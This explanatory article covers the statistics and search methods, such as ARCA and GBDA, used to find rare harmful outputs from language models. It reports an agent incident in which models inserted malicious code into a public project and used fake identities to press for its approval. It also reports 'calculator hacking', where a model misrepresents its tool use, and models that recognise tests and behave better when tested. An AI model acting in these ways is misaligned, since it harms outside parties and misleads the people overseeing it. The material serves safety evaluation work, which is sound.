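# Why rare harmful outputs from language models are hard to find

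## What a search for harmful outputs involves

A language model is a program that continues text. A user types a prompt, such as a question or an instruction, and the model produces an answer piece by piece, usually with some element of chance. Developers train the models behind chatbots to refuse dangerous requests and avoid abusive language, and before release they check the models' answers to test prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that these test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of prompts, while released models answer billions a day. A failure that occurs on average once in a million answers will probably not appear in such a test, but it will appear about a thousand times in every billion answers. Finding it before release is a search problem, and much of the difficulty comes from how language models produce text.

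### One test, step by step

The program first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. The small models studied in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. The model being tested, called the target model, converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding and does all further computation on those numbers.

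What comes out is a probability for every token in the vocabulary: the probability that this token comes next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for", after which their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and computes a fresh set of probabilities, and so on until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

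p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Any one answer of some length is improbable, even an ordinary one. If an answer has 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about half a percent. A tester wants to know the combined probability of all harmful answers, but there are far too many to add up one at a time.

The rule for picking tokens matters a good deal. Under greedy decoding the program always takes the most probable token, so in principle a prompt has exactly one answer. Under sampling it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature adjusts them first. Lecture slides from the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* give the formula, in which s(w) is the raw score, or logit, that the model computes for token w, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary:

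P_T(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(w′)/T)

At T = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. In the textbook example, T = 0.5 would cut the chance of "that" from 8 percent to about 2, and T = 2 would raise it to about 15. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Some systems also discard the least likely tokens before each draw, which rules out any answer that needs one of those tokens at that point. A model's failure rate therefore depends on its decoding settings, and a rate measured at one temperature may be a poor estimate of the rate at another.

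In practice, even greedy decoding can give different outputs for the same prompt. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. That order affects rounding, which sometimes changes the answer. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this as the main reason identical requests at temperature zero can return different text. A tester who reruns a prompt that produced a harmful output may therefore not get that output again.

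Then a judge scores the answer. The judge can be a person, a trained classifier or a few lines of code; *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) mentions a program that looks for social security numbers. The paper's own procedure is a loop in which one language model writes test questions, the target model answers and a classifier marks the offensive replies. Many judges return a graded severity score, and the tester chooses the cut-off. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used a judge with five grades from 0 to 1 and counted 0.75 and above as harmful. Judges sometimes flag harmless answers and sometimes miss harmful ones. A person can recheck a false alarm, but a missed failure doesn't appear in the results. Perez and colleagues suggest lowering the cut-off to catch more of these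 failures, though this also produces more false alarms.

The loop needs only black-box access, meaning the tester can send prompts and read answers. White-box access adds the model's weights, internal activations and gradients. A gradient measures how quickly a computation's result would rise or fall with a small change in each input number. Wu and Hilton use gradients to estimate how much a target token's score would change if one token in the prompt were replaced with another. The estimate is linear, so it can miss cases where tokens matter only in combination, such as a model that produces the target only when the last two prompt tokens match.

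### Finding, estimating and proving

The function h(x, y) equals 1 when the judge marks answer y to prompt x as harmful, and 0 otherwise. The search task is to find a prompt x whose answer y gives h(x, y) = 1, using at most n queries.

This leaves open which prompts are allowed. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) introduces a search algorithm called ARCA and uses it, among other things, to look for non-toxic prompts that a model continues with toxic statements about celebrities. If toxic prompts were allowed, the search could succeed by writing the insult into the prompt and letting the model carry on. The paper assumes greedy decoding, so the output is a fixed function f(x) of the prompt x. The search then looks for the prompt x and output o that maximise a score φ(x, o), subject to f(x) = o. The score reflects both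 how innocuous the prompt is and how harmful the output is. Perez and colleagues also require the prompt to be well-formed natural language, because they want failures that users might run into rather than gibberish that happens to work.

People who test models may have any of three goals, which the literature on aircraft and self-driving cars has distinguished for longer than the literature on language models. Corso, Moss and colleagues call finding a single failure falsification (*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2020). One counterexample is enough to refute a claim that a system is safe. It is poor evidence of how many other failures there are, especially since falsification methods tend to converge on one failure, such as the most likely or most severe, and leave the rest of the space unexplored (*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box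 Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, 2024).

Unlike falsification, estimating how often failures occur requires a prompt distribution D, a stated source of prompts relative to which a failure counts as rare. Changing D changes the estimate, even for the same model. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) treats estimation as the more general task because a method that maps the distribution of failures will find individual failures along the way. This is true of methods that work through failing inputs, but Wu and Hilton also tried methods that fit a distribution to the model's activations and extrapolate into its tail, which can estimate a probability without finding a failing prompt. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied events with true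 probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They report that, for the rarest targets, methods that search for failing prompts often find none and estimate the probability as zero.

Showing that no failure exists is a much stronger demand, because the claim covers every admissible prompt. Engineers call this formal verification, and it requires a mathematical model of the system. Corso and colleagues note that researchers have verified properties of small neural networks this way, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for it. Sampling cannot replace formal verification, since complete coverage might take a prohibitive or infinite number of samples. In practice, testers of language models make a weaker claim. When a search finds no failures, Perez and colleagues claim only evidence of low risk on the distribution of cases tested.

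### Two sources of rarity

An answer depends on the prompt and, under sampling, on chance, so a failure can be rare for either reason. The 2025 paper by Jones and colleagues defines the elicitation probability of a prompt as the probability that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. In the notation above, p(x) is the probability that h(x, y) = 1 when y is a sampled answer to x. The overall failure rate is its average over the prompt distribution:

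P = E[p(x)], with x drawn from D.

Wu and Hilton study only the variation between prompts. They run their models at temperature zero, where p(x) is either 0 or 1, so P is the share of prompts that fail. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) hold the prompt fixed and study the randomness in sampling. They ask, for example, how often a small model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read.

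An experiment by Angell and colleagues shows most clearly how much chance can matter for safety. They took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, and gave them to five models trained to refuse, without adding tricks to get around that training. For each request, they generated one greedy answer and then 10,000 samples at temperature 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
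|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For the right-hand column, the judge checked 10,000 answers per request, so even rare mistakes could inflate the percentages. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, independently each time, those mistakes alone would cause about 63 percent of requests to be counted as producing a harmful answer. The 17.9 percent for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge errs much less often than that, at least on that model's answers, so false alarms probably do not explain the larger figures. The requests were harmful by design, so the percentages are not failure rates for ordinary traffic, but they clearly show that sampling one answer per prompt misses many harmful outputs.

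Two imaginary models, both with P equal to one in a million, show why it matters where the rarity comes from. In the uniform model, every prompt has p(x) = 0.000001, so any prompt will produce a harmful answer about once in a million samples. In the trigger model, one prompt in a million always produces a harmful answer (p(x) = 1), and all other prompts never do (p(x) = 0).

A tester who draws n prompts from D and reads one answer to each cannot tell these models apart, because the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ for both. Jones and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, define two measures that do distinguish them. The worst-query risk is the largest p(x) among n sampled prompts, and the behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose p(x) exceeds some threshold. For the uniform model, the worst-query risk is one in a million for any n, and the behaviour frequency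 is zero with a threshold of one half. For the trigger model, the behaviour frequency is one in a million, and the worst-query risk is 0 unless the sample includes a failing prompt, in which case it is 1.

Searching for better prompts is a waste of effort on the uniform model, since there are none. The tester should pick any prompt and study its answers, either by sampling many of them or by sampling from a proposal distribution, a substitute source that produces harmful answers more often, and then correcting for the substitution. Greedy decoding would probably hide the problem. On the trigger model, repeating a prompt wastes effort because later answers add no information to the first. The tester should spend each query on a new prompt and use any available signal of where failing prompts lie, such as a gradient or a severity score that rises before the answer itself turns harmful. A guided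 search won't help if p(x) jumps from 0 to 1 without such a signal.

The models also differ in what happens after release. Anyone who finds the trigger model's failing prompt can reuse and share it. If that prompt comes to make up one percent of queries, P rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, even though the model has not changed. Changing the mix of prompts cannot raise P for the uniform model.

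Real models seem to combine the two patterns. The 2025 paper reports that many prompts have a small but non-zero probability of eliciting harmful output, often below 0.01, and that risk is frequently concentrated in the prompts with the highest probabilities. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no adversarial intent, could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A tester therefore has to divide the budget of n queries between trying different prompts and sampling repeatedly from at least some of them.

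Jones and colleagues gave three reasons in 2023 why the search over prompts is hard. First, very few prompts produce the target behaviour, so most queries return an unremarkable answer. Second, prompts are made of discrete tokens, so a tester cannot shift one slightly in the direction of a gradient and still have text. Third, the models are large and non-linear, so each query takes a lot of compute and the effect of changing one token can depend on the rest of the prompt.

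## Why random testing misses rare failures

To look for harmful outputs by direct sampling, testers draw prompts from the prompt distribution, collect the model's answers and count the failures. This needs only black-box access, and on average the share of failures in the sample equals the true failure rate. However, a failure that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many tests to find.

### The arithmetic of direct sampling

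Suppose each test fails with probability p, independently of the others. One test passes with probability 1 − p, so the probability that all n tests pass is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np),

where the approximation holds for small p. If p is one in 10,000, a thousand tests all pass with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.905, so the tester sees nothing wrong about 90 percent of the time. For a 95 percent chance of at least one failure, (1 − p)ⁿ has to fall to 0.05. That takes n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), or about 30,000 tests.

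If a model fails each test independently with probability p, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because ln(0.05) is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is a 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate. A thousand tests without a failure therefore give a bound of 0.3 percent, which would still allow 3,000 failures a day at a million queries a day. A model with a failure rate above the bound would fail at least once in at least 95 percent of such test series. This doesn't mean the true rate has a 95 percent probability of being below 3/n, since that probability also depends on how plausible different rates were before testing.

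Measuring the rate takes many more tests than finding one failure. The number of failures in n tests has mean np and standard deviation √(np(1 − p)). Dividing the second by the first gives the relative error of the estimate:

√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np).

When failures are rare, the precision of an estimated failure rate depends on how many failures the tester expects to see. An expected count of 100 failures gives a relative error of 10 percent. If one output in 10,000 is a failure, reaching that count takes a million tests. At the same rate, a service that answers a million queries a day would produce about 100 failures daily.

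| Failure rate | Chance that 1,000 tests show no failure | Tests for a 95% chance of at least one failure | Tests for a 10% relative error | Average failures per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 300 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90.5% | 30,000 | 1 million | 100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 3 million | 100 million | 1 |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.99% | 30 million | 1 billion | 0.1 |

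The average number of failures is easy to confuse with the chance of at least one failure. Angell and colleagues equate the two in an example with a million queries a day and a failure rate of one in a million. The average is one failure a day, but the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63 percent.

A sample large enough to measure mild failures may be far too small to find severe ones. The expected number of samples beyond a severity threshold is the sample size times the probability of exceeding that threshold (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*). If a mild failure occurs in one of every 100 answers, 10,000 answers are enough to estimate its rate to within about 10 percent. But if the severe form occurs in one of every 100,000, a sample of that size would contain no examples of it nine times out of ten.

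All these figures assume independent tests, which several answers to the same prompt are not. Suppose a tester draws m prompts and samples k answers to each, for n = mk answers in total. With P as the overall failure rate and p(x) as the elicitation probability of prompt x, the variance of the estimated rate is

(P(1 − P)/n) · (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where ρ = Var(p(x))/(P(1 − P)).

In the uniform model of the previous section, ρ is 0, so repeating prompts loses no precision. In the trigger model, ρ is 1, so 100 answers to each of 100 prompts give no more information about the overall rate than one answer to each. If new prompts take no effort to obtain, reading one answer to each of n new prompts is therefore never a worse way to estimate the overall rate than reading n answers to fewer prompts.

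### Repeating and rewording one request

Repeating a prompt many times helps a tester estimate how likely it is to fail. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers from each model to each of 313 harmful requests, and found harmful answers to many more requests than they had with a single greedy answer per request.

Olmo-3-7B still gave no harmful answer to 82 percent of the requests, but this doesn't show that it never would. By the rule of three, each of those requests could still have an elicitation probability of up to three in 10,000. The estimates for requests that did fail can also be quite rough. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 suggest a probability of one in 1,000, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. (Angell and colleagues use this example too, but a misprint makes their upper limit ten times too small.)

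The number of samples affected which model looked safer. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples the order reversed. This can happen because, if each answer to a request has probability p of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful answer in k samples is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose one model answers 2 percent of requests harmfully half the time and never answers the others harmfully, while another has a one in 10,000 chance of answering any request harmfully. With one sample per request, the first model gives harmful answers to 1 percent of requests and the second to 0.01 percent. After 10,000 samples per request, the figures are 2 percent and 63 percent.

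The more useful comparison depends on who sends the requests. If all requests are equally common, the first model gives ordinary users 100 times as many harmful answers as the second. But someone who can resubmit a request thousands of times will get a harmful answer to far more requests from the second model.

Angell and colleagues then varied the wording. They had xAI's Grok-3 write 25 non-adversarial rewordings of each of 309 requests; it refused to reword the other four, which concerned biosecurity. For each wording, they estimated the probability of a harmful answer by importance sampling, which draws answers from a less safe version of the model and corrects for the difference. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability was about 1 in 7.7 million with the original wording and 28% with the rewording most likely to get a harmful answer. For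 Phi-4, the estimates were about 1 in a million and 19%.

A tester sampling directly from Llama-3.1-8B would need nearly eight million answers, on average, to see one failure on the original wording, and about four on the rewording. A tester who sampled 10,000 answers to the original wording would almost certainly see no failures and would report an upper bound of three in 10,000 on the failure rate. That bound would be correct for the original wording but almost a thousand times too low for the rewording.

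These figures are somewhat uncertain, because picking the highest of 25 estimates favours those that happen to err upwards, and direct sampling could not realistically check the smallest values. High estimates are easier to check. When Angell and colleagues sampled directly from the rewordings with the highest estimates, they got harmful answers in fewer attempts, so the large increases are probably real.

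Automated searches for failing prompts often check only one answer per prompt. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 0.28 produces a harmless answer 72 percent of the time, so such a search would usually discard it. Angell and colleagues suggest that sampling each prompt repeatedly could let these searches find failures with fewer prompts.

### Sampling more varied answers

Repeated samples from a model trained to refuse are mostly near-identical refusals. Several researchers have therefore tried to make the samples more varied so that testers see unusual answers sooner.

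*Output Scouting* (Bell and Fonseca, 2024) describes an early attempt to find rare harmful outputs. An auditor may query a model 1,000 times and wants to know whether it ever gives disastrous advice, such as telling someone to ignore a court summons. A program samples each token at an auxiliary temperature and records the probability the token would have had at the model's normal temperature. It takes the geometric mean of these probabilities as the answer's normalised probability, so that long answers don't count as rare merely because they are long. The program estimates how the auxiliary temperature affects this value, then adjusts the temperature to produce answers across a chosen range of probabilities.

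In the court summons case, 1,000 ordinary samples from Llama-3-8B contained 6 disastrous answers. Scouting evenly across the range of normalised probabilities found 19, and scouting that favoured improbable answers found 28. However, Bell and Fonseca warn against equating rare answers with disastrous ones. Many disastrous answers had a fairly high normalised probability because they began with a few unlikely tokens, such as a "yes", and continued with likely ones.

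The 6 failures in 1,000 ordinary samples give an estimated failure rate of 0.6 percent at the model's normal settings, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.3 percent. The 28 failures in 1,000 from scouting don't estimate that rate, because the program deliberately changed how often each answer appears. To recover the rate, an auditor would have to weight each answer by its probability at the normal settings divided by its probability under scouting, and the normalised probability alone is not enough to calculate that weight. Scouting also gave only a modest gain, finding three to five times as many failures. Ordinary sampling could already find this failure, so the case doesn't show that scouting would help with failures of one in a million.

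In *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) varied the meaning of whole answers. They first tested Qwen2.5-7B on 100 prompts from each of four safety benchmarks. The share of prompts with at least one unsafe answer rose as they sampled more answers, as it must on average. It also rose when they increased the temperature or sampled from more of the unlikely tokens, although very high temperatures can make answers incoherent.

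The Progressive Diverse Population Sampling method starts with many short beginnings of answers. It keeps promising ones that differ in meaning, extends them, and prunes again, which avoids completing hundreds of similar refusals. This relies on unsafe answers differing in meaning from refusals. In plots of 1,024 answers from Llama-2-13B to each of three prompts, unsafe answers and refusals mostly formed separate clusters, with some overlap.

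The method was as successful as large-scale ordinary sampling and used 8 to 29 percent as much computation. The unsafe answers it found were also more useful for safety training, after which attacks succeeded 24 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent after training on answers from ordinary sampling.

Like scouting, this method finds failures, but its success rate is not the model's failure rate. Hajra and colleagues report the share of prompts for which the final set contains an unsafe answer, and that share depends on how many answers the program keeps and which ones it prunes. The method can show that the model is able to produce a harmful answer, but developers need another estimate of how often users will see it.

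### Testing on realistic conversations

Estimating how often users will see a failure also requires prompts like the ones they send. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tried to get these from de-identified ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had a new model write the next answer. They used automated graders to check the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from harassment to false claims about using tools. After release, they ran the same graders on real traffic and compared the rates. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

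Realistic prompts also make it harder for a model to recognise a test. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it does in use, so its measured failure rate would be too low. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4 percent of real conversations, 5.1 percent of simulated ones and at least 98.9 percent of conventional evaluations as tests.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 for forecasts made by simulating deployment. These forecasts were also more accurate than those based on OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of the 13 kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, while the challenging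 prompts did so for 7. The simulation was not clearly more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, it was closer in 11 of 20 categories, and the planned statistical test showed no overall advantage.

Challenging prompts, which are selected for producing failures, make failures easy to see but don't show how often a model fails in real use. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed harassment on 21 percent of the challenging prompts, but in only 63 of every 100,000 real answers. The two rates can also move in opposite directions. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, failures involving violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8 to 4.1 percent on the challenging prompts but fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 answers in production. Eshra and colleagues make a similar criticism of automated red teaming, which shows where and how a model fails but not how likely those failures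 are under an independently chosen prompt distribution.

Deployment simulation keeps that probability, but it still samples directly, so it becomes imprecise when failures are rare. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The GPT-5.4 forecast drew on about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2, so a behaviour at exactly that rate would appear once on average and would have a 37 percent chance of not appearing at all. Forecasts for behaviours somewhat above this limit are also imprecise. The forecast for extremist content was 1.3 per 100,000 answers, while the rate after release was 4.6 per 100,000. That forecast corresponds to two or three flagged answers, which gives a relative error of about 60 percent.

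More samples would not have fixed the largest forecasting error. "Calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search, had a forecast rate of 1.7 per 100,000 and a real rate of 35.2. At the real rate, 200,000 conversations should have contained about 70 cases, but the forecast rate implies about three. Chance can't plausibly explain this gap, which Williams and colleagues attribute mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments.

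Finding kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has defined in advance takes even more data. For their check of real GPT-5.4 traffic, Williams and colleagues assumed that an audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5 percent chance of missing any of them, which left a 0.5 percent chance of missing each one. To meet that standard, a behaviour must be expected to appear about 20 times in the sample of roughly 700,000 conversations, or about once in 35,000. The audit found no new kinds. This is evidence only against behaviours at least that common, and only if the audit was as sensitive as assumed.

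Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of missing it is about 90 percent, the same as the chance of missing a one-in-10,000 failure in a thousand tests. They suggest sampling more heavily where failures are likely, then correcting for the bias this introduces. This method would not help with failures that depend on a new capability or tool if earlier conversations never used it.

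The estimates also apply only to the traffic sampled. The main study excluded business accounts, API traffic, conversations with file attachments, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for model improvement. Outside researchers have no access to the private logs, so Williams and colleagues tested a substitute, 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The public data is still useful for common failures, but if a failure never appears in 100,000 conversations, the upper bound on its rate is still three in 100,000.

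### When each test is an agent run

Testers can run hundreds of thousands of tests when each is a single answer. Running that many is much harder with agents, which are models that work through a task over many steps, running commands and using tools. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, came across rare misbehaviour by agents. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff had run a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models, leaving internet access on and the developers' cyber-misuse filters off. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval, which a human maintainer refused.

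One such run shows that the behaviour is possible, but the 122 runs allow only a rough estimate of how often it happens. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3 percent). If the runs were independent, the 95 percent confidence intervals for these rates would be about 10 to 36 percent for Mythos 5 and 0.1 to 15 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

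The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and files on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by Mythos 5. These intervals therefore understate the uncertainty. Some runs also had a faulty task description that led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour would be in other settings.

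The other five models shared 44 runs and took no such actions, which is weak evidence that they never would. At about nine runs each, a model could misbehave in 28 percent of runs and still have a 5 percent chance of a clean record. (The rule of three gives 33 percent here, because the approximation is poor for so few tests.)

Even if AISI's 122 runs are pooled and treated as independent runs of a single system, they would have a 95 percent chance of revealing a behaviour only if it occurs in at least 2.4 percent of runs. The chance falls to 11 percent for a behaviour that occurs in one run in 1,000, and to 1.2 percent for one that occurs in one run in 10,000. A 95 percent chance of revealing the rarer of these two behaviours would require about 30,000 independent runs, nearly 250 times as many as AISI carried out.

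## Why text prompts resist gradient descent

Direct sampling shows only whether the model gave a harmful answer, not how close it came. A tester with white-box access can measure how close it came from the model's token probabilities, and can use gradients to estimate which changes to the prompt would bring it closer. Researchers have long used gradients to find inputs that fool image classifiers, but the method works much less well on text.

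### Where the slope disappears

Gradient descent reduces a loss L by taking many small steps. At each step, the program computes the gradient of L at the current input z and moves a short way in the opposite direction:

z ← z − η∇L(z),

where η is the step size. To maximise a score instead, the program moves along the gradient. Either way, the input has to be able to change by small amounts, and the loss has to change with it.

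Images meet both conditions because a slightly brighter pixel still gives a valid image and shifts the classifier's confidence slightly. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recall in *Position* that automated attacks on image classifiers outperformed people and consistently found the worst cases.

A language model also computes with continuous numbers, the embeddings of its tokens, and it can take a point halfway between the embeddings of "cat" and "dog" as input. But no token has that embedding, so no user can type it. Rounding to the nearest token after a gradient step either gives back the original token, which undoes the step, or gives a different token whose effect may be quite different.

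A second problem is that the output changes only in jumps. Suppose a model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next token and "the" 0.33. A change that moves these probabilities to 0.39 and 0.38 nearly switches the output, but greedy decoding still picks "all" because it takes the argmax, the option with the highest value, however small its lead. The output is therefore constant between jumps, and its slope is zero wherever it is defined. A yes-or-no judge's score is also flat, since it is 0 for almost every prompt.

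The usual remedy is to choose a harmful output o and raise the logarithm of its probability, log p(o | x), which changes smoothly with the embeddings. The logarithm also measures progress long before any failure appears. Raising p from one in a billion to one in 100 million adds 2.3 to the logarithm, as much as raising p from 1 percent to 10 percent. However, the tester has to specify an output or a score that describes it, and the probability of one output is only part of the elicitation probability, which covers every harmful answer.

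### How ARCA replaces one token at a time

ARCA, the search algorithm that Jones and colleagues published in 2023, has to maximise the score φ(x, o) while keeping o equal to f(x), the model's greedy answer. The argmax in f gives this constraint no usable slope, so ARCA solves a different problem:

maximise φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x).

The number λ sets the weight on the output's probability. The two problems are closely related. If p(o | x) is above one half, every factor in the product of token probabilities is also above one half. Each token of o is then the most probable one at its position, so greedy decoding produces o and f(x) = o. Jones and colleagues found that f(x) = o often holds at much lower probabilities too.

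The program starts from random tokens and improves them by coordinate ascent, changing one position at a time while the others stay fixed. It goes through the prompt x and then the output o, and stops when f(x) = o and φ passes a threshold, or after a maximum number of rounds. Because the search can change o as well as x, it can make the output more toxic directly, without first finding a prompt that does so.

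Write o[i→v] for the output with token v at position i. The best replacement is the v that maximises

s(v) = φ(x, o[i→v]) + λ log p(o[i→v] | x).

Computing s(v) exactly takes one forward pass, a full run of the model, for each token v, so a single update with a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens would take 48,262 passes. ARCA instead ranks the vocabulary using an estimate that takes less computation, then computes s(v) exactly only for the top k tokens (k was 32 in the experiments).

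The estimate comes from a first-order approximation, which treats a function as a straight line around a known point. For a function g of the embedding, and a token u where the gradient is known,

g(v) ≈ g(u) + (e_v − e_u) · ∇g(u) = e_v · ∇g(u) + constant,

where e_v is the embedding of v. The constant is the same for every v, so the dot product e_v · ∇g(u) is enough for ranking. One gradient and one matrix multiplication therefore rank the entire vocabulary.

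This does not work for the output tokens. The gradient at output position i captures how that token, once in the text, affects the probabilities of later tokens. It carries no information about how probable the token itself is, because the model computes that from the tokens before it. At the last position there are no later tokens, so the gradient of log p(o | x) is zero. ARCA deals with this by splitting s(v) into two terms:

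- an exact term, λ log p(o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁, v | x)
- an approximated term, φ(x, o[i→v]) + λ log p(oᵢ₊₁, …, oₙ | x, o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁, v)

The model outputs a probability for each possible next token, so a single forward pass gives the exact term for every v. Only the second term needs the linear estimate. When the program updates a prompt token, there is no exact term, so it estimates the whole objective.

ARCA also changes where it takes the gradient. Earlier methods took it at the token currently in place. ARCA puts m random tokens u₁, …, uₘ in that position, computes the gradient at each and averages the results:

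estimate(v) = (1/m) Σ e_v · ∇g(uⱼ).

The experiments used 32 random tokens, which the program can process as one batch. Jones and colleagues conjecture that averaging over these tokens makes the estimate less noisy and more accurate across the whole vocabulary, because a linear approximation gets worse farther from the point where it was taken.

### Two simpler approaches

*AutoPrompt* (2020) introduced a method of the same name for building prompts that draw out information stored in a model. It ranks replacement tokens using a single gradient, taken at the current token, which takes roughly one forward pass and one backward pass (the computation that yields the gradient). The version that Jones and colleagues tested against ARCA also computes the exact objective for the best-ranked tokens, but its ranking relies on one linear approximation of the whole objective, without averaging or an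 exact term.

GBDA, a 2021 method by Guo and colleagues, uses a continuous relaxation: it replaces the discrete choice of token with quantities that can change gradually. Each position gets a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the program adjusts a table Θ of these probabilities to maximise the expected objective:

maximise E[φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x)], with x and o drawn according to Θ.

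In principle, optimizing this average loses nothing, because an average cannot exceed the best value that goes into it, and the optimal Θ can put all its weight on the best prompt and output. But drawing a token is another discontinuous step, so GBDA uses Gumbel-softmax, which gives the model a weighted blend of token embeddings instead of a single token's embedding. When the search ends, the program takes the most probable token at each position, and these tokens may not score well even if the blend did.

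*A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering* (2025) describes a related method that rounds the continuous embedding to the nearest token at every iteration, which keeps the search closer to real text. More often, researchers who optimise continuous prompts leave them as embeddings, known as soft prompts. These can help adapt a model to a task, but if a soft prompt makes the model fail, a user may not be able to cause the same failure by typing.

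### When the linear estimate picks the wrong token

A small invented example shows how a gradient can mislead. Suppose each embedding is a single number e, and the true score is 2e − e². The current token has e = 0, so its score is 0 and the slope there is 2. The linear estimate for any other token is therefore 2e.

| Candidate | Embedding e | Linear estimate | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
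| B | 3 | 6 | −3 |
| C | −0.5 | −1 | −1.25 |

The estimate ranks B first, although B is the worst of the three and worse than the current token. The slope at zero is correct, but the score peaks at e = 1 and then falls, and B lies well past the peak. A program that checked only the top candidate would find no improvement, but it would find A if it checked the top two.

Averaging the slopes would not put A first either. The slopes at A, B and C are 0, −4 and 3, which average −1/3 and give the ranking C, A, B. On a line, a linear estimate with any slope puts one of the outermost tokens first, and A lies between the other two. Subtracting a penalty of 2.5 for each unit of distance from the current token does put A first, with scores of −0.5 for A, −1.5 for B and −2.25 for C.

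With real embeddings, a distant token can also outrank a nearer one that lies in a better direction. *TAO-Attack* (2026) traces this to the dot product, which combines a step's length with how well it follows the gradient.

*Faster-GCG* (2024) measured how closely the gradient's ranking of candidate tokens matches their true ranking. At every tenth step of a 100-step search, it compared the two rankings for 64 tokens that the gradient had shortlisted. Agreement was 0.044, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none, and adding a distance penalty raised it to 0.285. These figures show that the gradient barely ordered the tokens in its shortlist, but not whether those tokens were better than 64 random ones.

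For this reason, the methods use the gradient to propose tokens and the exact objective to choose among them. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the computed gradient with a predicted one but still checks candidates against the exact objective. In *FlashRT*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) report that a search can still succeed with a reasonably accurate gradient, but errors in computing the objective may send it in the wrong direction.

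### What the 2023 experiments found

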